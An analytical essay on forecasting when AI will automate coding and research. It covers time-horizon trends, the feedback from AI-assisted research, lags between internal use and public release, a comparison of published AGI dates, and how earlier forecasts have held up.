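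The 9% comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, so it has the same weaknesses as the uplift surveys. Writing code faster also doesn't necessarily mean faster discoveries. Both problems suggest the true figure could be lower, but Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that it has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

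The main argument against acceleration is that other inputs will become scarce. Faster coding helps a company little if it lacks the computation to run more experiments, and AI systems may remain poor at choosing which experiments to run. Past algorithmic progress also depended on growing computation, and shortages of power or capital may slow that growth. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding more agents to a problem brings more repetition and waste, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. In the other direction, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also count the extra research that a richer economy can pay for. In their simplest simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes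 this automation and does not estimate when it will happen.

Watching for the trend to accelerate may not show whether this feedback has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback with a reproduction number, as in epidemiology. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. The paper shows that this can begin before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without such feedback. Steady growth in the time horizon is therefore only weak evidence against feedback, and the jump in 2024 is only weak evidence for it. Direct measurements of AI's contribution to research would be more informative than another year of time-horizon data.

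### When release dates mislead

METR's series plots each system at its release date, but the developer may have been using it for some time by then. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its release on 7 April. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, it grows by about 25% in six weeks. A constant lag shifts the whole curve later without changing its growth rate, but a lag that grows over time makes progress look slower than it is.

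A gap in the public series can come from a pause in training or from a withheld release. If a developer stops training for six months, capability itself may stop growing, though researchers can keep working on algorithms. If it instead finishes a system and withholds it for six months, the public series falls behind by a factor of 2.6, but the company's own researchers may already be using the better system, so a model of research feedback has to include it.

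A Kalman filter handles a gap in the data by continuing the trend with growing uncertainty until the next reading. This works if the reason for the gap is unrelated to capability. But developers are most likely to hold back the systems they consider dangerous, which tend to be the strongest, so the missing readings would probably have been high. A forecaster can correct for this by modeling stronger systems as less likely to be released, or by dating systems from their first internal use where she knows it.

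The meaning of a forecast also depends on whether it allows for pauses. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has stated that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. On this assumption, Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in that update, gives a 60% chance that the automated coder will arrive by January 2030. If there were a 30% chance that a deliberate slowdown would postpone it past that date, the unconditional figure would be 42%. A pause would therefore make his 60% harder to check, because a missed date wouldn't prove it wrong.

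### Comparing the dates

Published dates for "AGI" range from this decade to the next century, and much of the range comes from forecasters answering different questions.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | median mid-2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
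| Kwa, February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | median 2032 |
| Metaculus and Manifold combined, December 2025 | AGI, under several definitions | 50% by 2030 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | median 2047 |
| The same survey | All occupations fully automatable | median 2116 |

The AI Futures Project's August update moved its members' April dates slightly earlier. The first four rows concern work inside AI companies, while the survey questions cover everything people do. An automated coder could arrive in 2028 and machines that outperform people at every task only in 2047, if physical work or slow experiments take two more decades. Kokotajlo and Lifland would disagree with such a long gap, because they expect automated research to remove the other obstacles within a few years. Their disagreement with the surveyed researchers is therefore partly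 about definitions and partly about how much automated research would speed up further progress.

The 69 years between the two survey answers are harder to explain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked. It attributes the gap to deployment, since employers have to adopt machines before labour is automated. But the survey question, as the AI Futures Project quotes it, is when occupations become *automatable*. A machine that outperforms people at every task should make nearly all occupations automatable at once, even if nobody adopts it, so part of the gap probably comes from inconsistent answers. Sarma and colleagues report that wording alone can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

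Forecasts differ even when they use the same definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and milestone, but their median settings in April gave dates 17 months apart. Fourteen of those months came from the horizon threshold. Compared with Lifland, Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder could be less reliable and would have to do shorter tasks. They differ on task length partly because they count time differently when many people work in parallel. The gap grows to two years in their final medians because each adjusts the model's output by judgment. Lifland adds time for errors in the model and shortages of data. A single median also doesn't show how widely a forecast is spread. In December 2025, Lifland's distribution ran from mid-2027 at the 10th percentile to 2085 at the 90th.

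### How well have AI forecasts done?

Short-range forecasts of benchmark scores are the easiest to check. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on 38 language models. They sorted the models by release date, fitted each method to the earlier ones and tested it on the next group. Predicting benchmark scores directly from release date with an S-curve gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points for the leading models. Two other methods used release date to extrapolate a general measure of ability in a straight line, then converted that measure to a score with an S-curve. The error fell to 8.2 points with a measure built from other benchmarks and 9.5 with ratings from users who compared pairs of answers. Using training computation instead of release date increased the error in both two-step methods but slightly reduced it in the direct one.

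They used the version with user ratings to forecast scores for January 2026:

| Benchmark | Simple agent | Best available agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |

The 33-point gap between the software forecasts comes from the tools and prompts around the model, and is over three times the typical error in the backtest. On the same benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with a simple agent and 62% with the best public one. A forecaster who got the model's ability right could still miss by 30 points if she misjudged how much work people would put into using it. A result of 70% would be well above the forecast for simple agents but well below the one for stronger agents, so anyone scoring the forecasts has to compare each with results from the same type of agent. Pimpale and colleagues also left out the gains from letting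 models reason for longer, and warned that their forecasts might be too cautious.

*AI 2027* made longer-range predictions, and its authors have graded them. In April 2026 they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August they raised the estimate to 70–90%. Some of this increase may come from changes in the grading, since they removed several older predictions and revised others. The scenario placed China's best systems about six months behind America's, and Epoch AI's index puts the gap at about seven months. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened, and it overestimated the security of AI companies and how much the public would care about AI.

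If progress is slower than in *AI 2027*, that does not necessarily mean its authors' forecasts were wrong by the same amount, because some of their median dates were later than the scenario's. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out, and that 2027 was his single most likely year. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030.

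If progress continues at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. Progress in the scenario speeds up sharply once AI does most of the research, so real progress would also have to speed up to stay at a constant fraction of that pace. The first year and a half mainly tested the part of the scenario before this speedup.

Forecasts of AGI have hardly any track record. Moravec's forecast date of 2010 has passed, but most of the others are still in the future, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Revisions provide some indirect evidence of how reliable the forecasts are. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years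 earlier. Bayesian forecasters should revise their dates when they learn something, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of a revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. A single large shift is compatible with this, but a long run of shifts in one direction would suggest that they were underreacting to the evidence. Kokotajlo's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, so they don't show that pattern, though swings of more than a year within months suggest that his stated medians are much less stable than the trends behind them.
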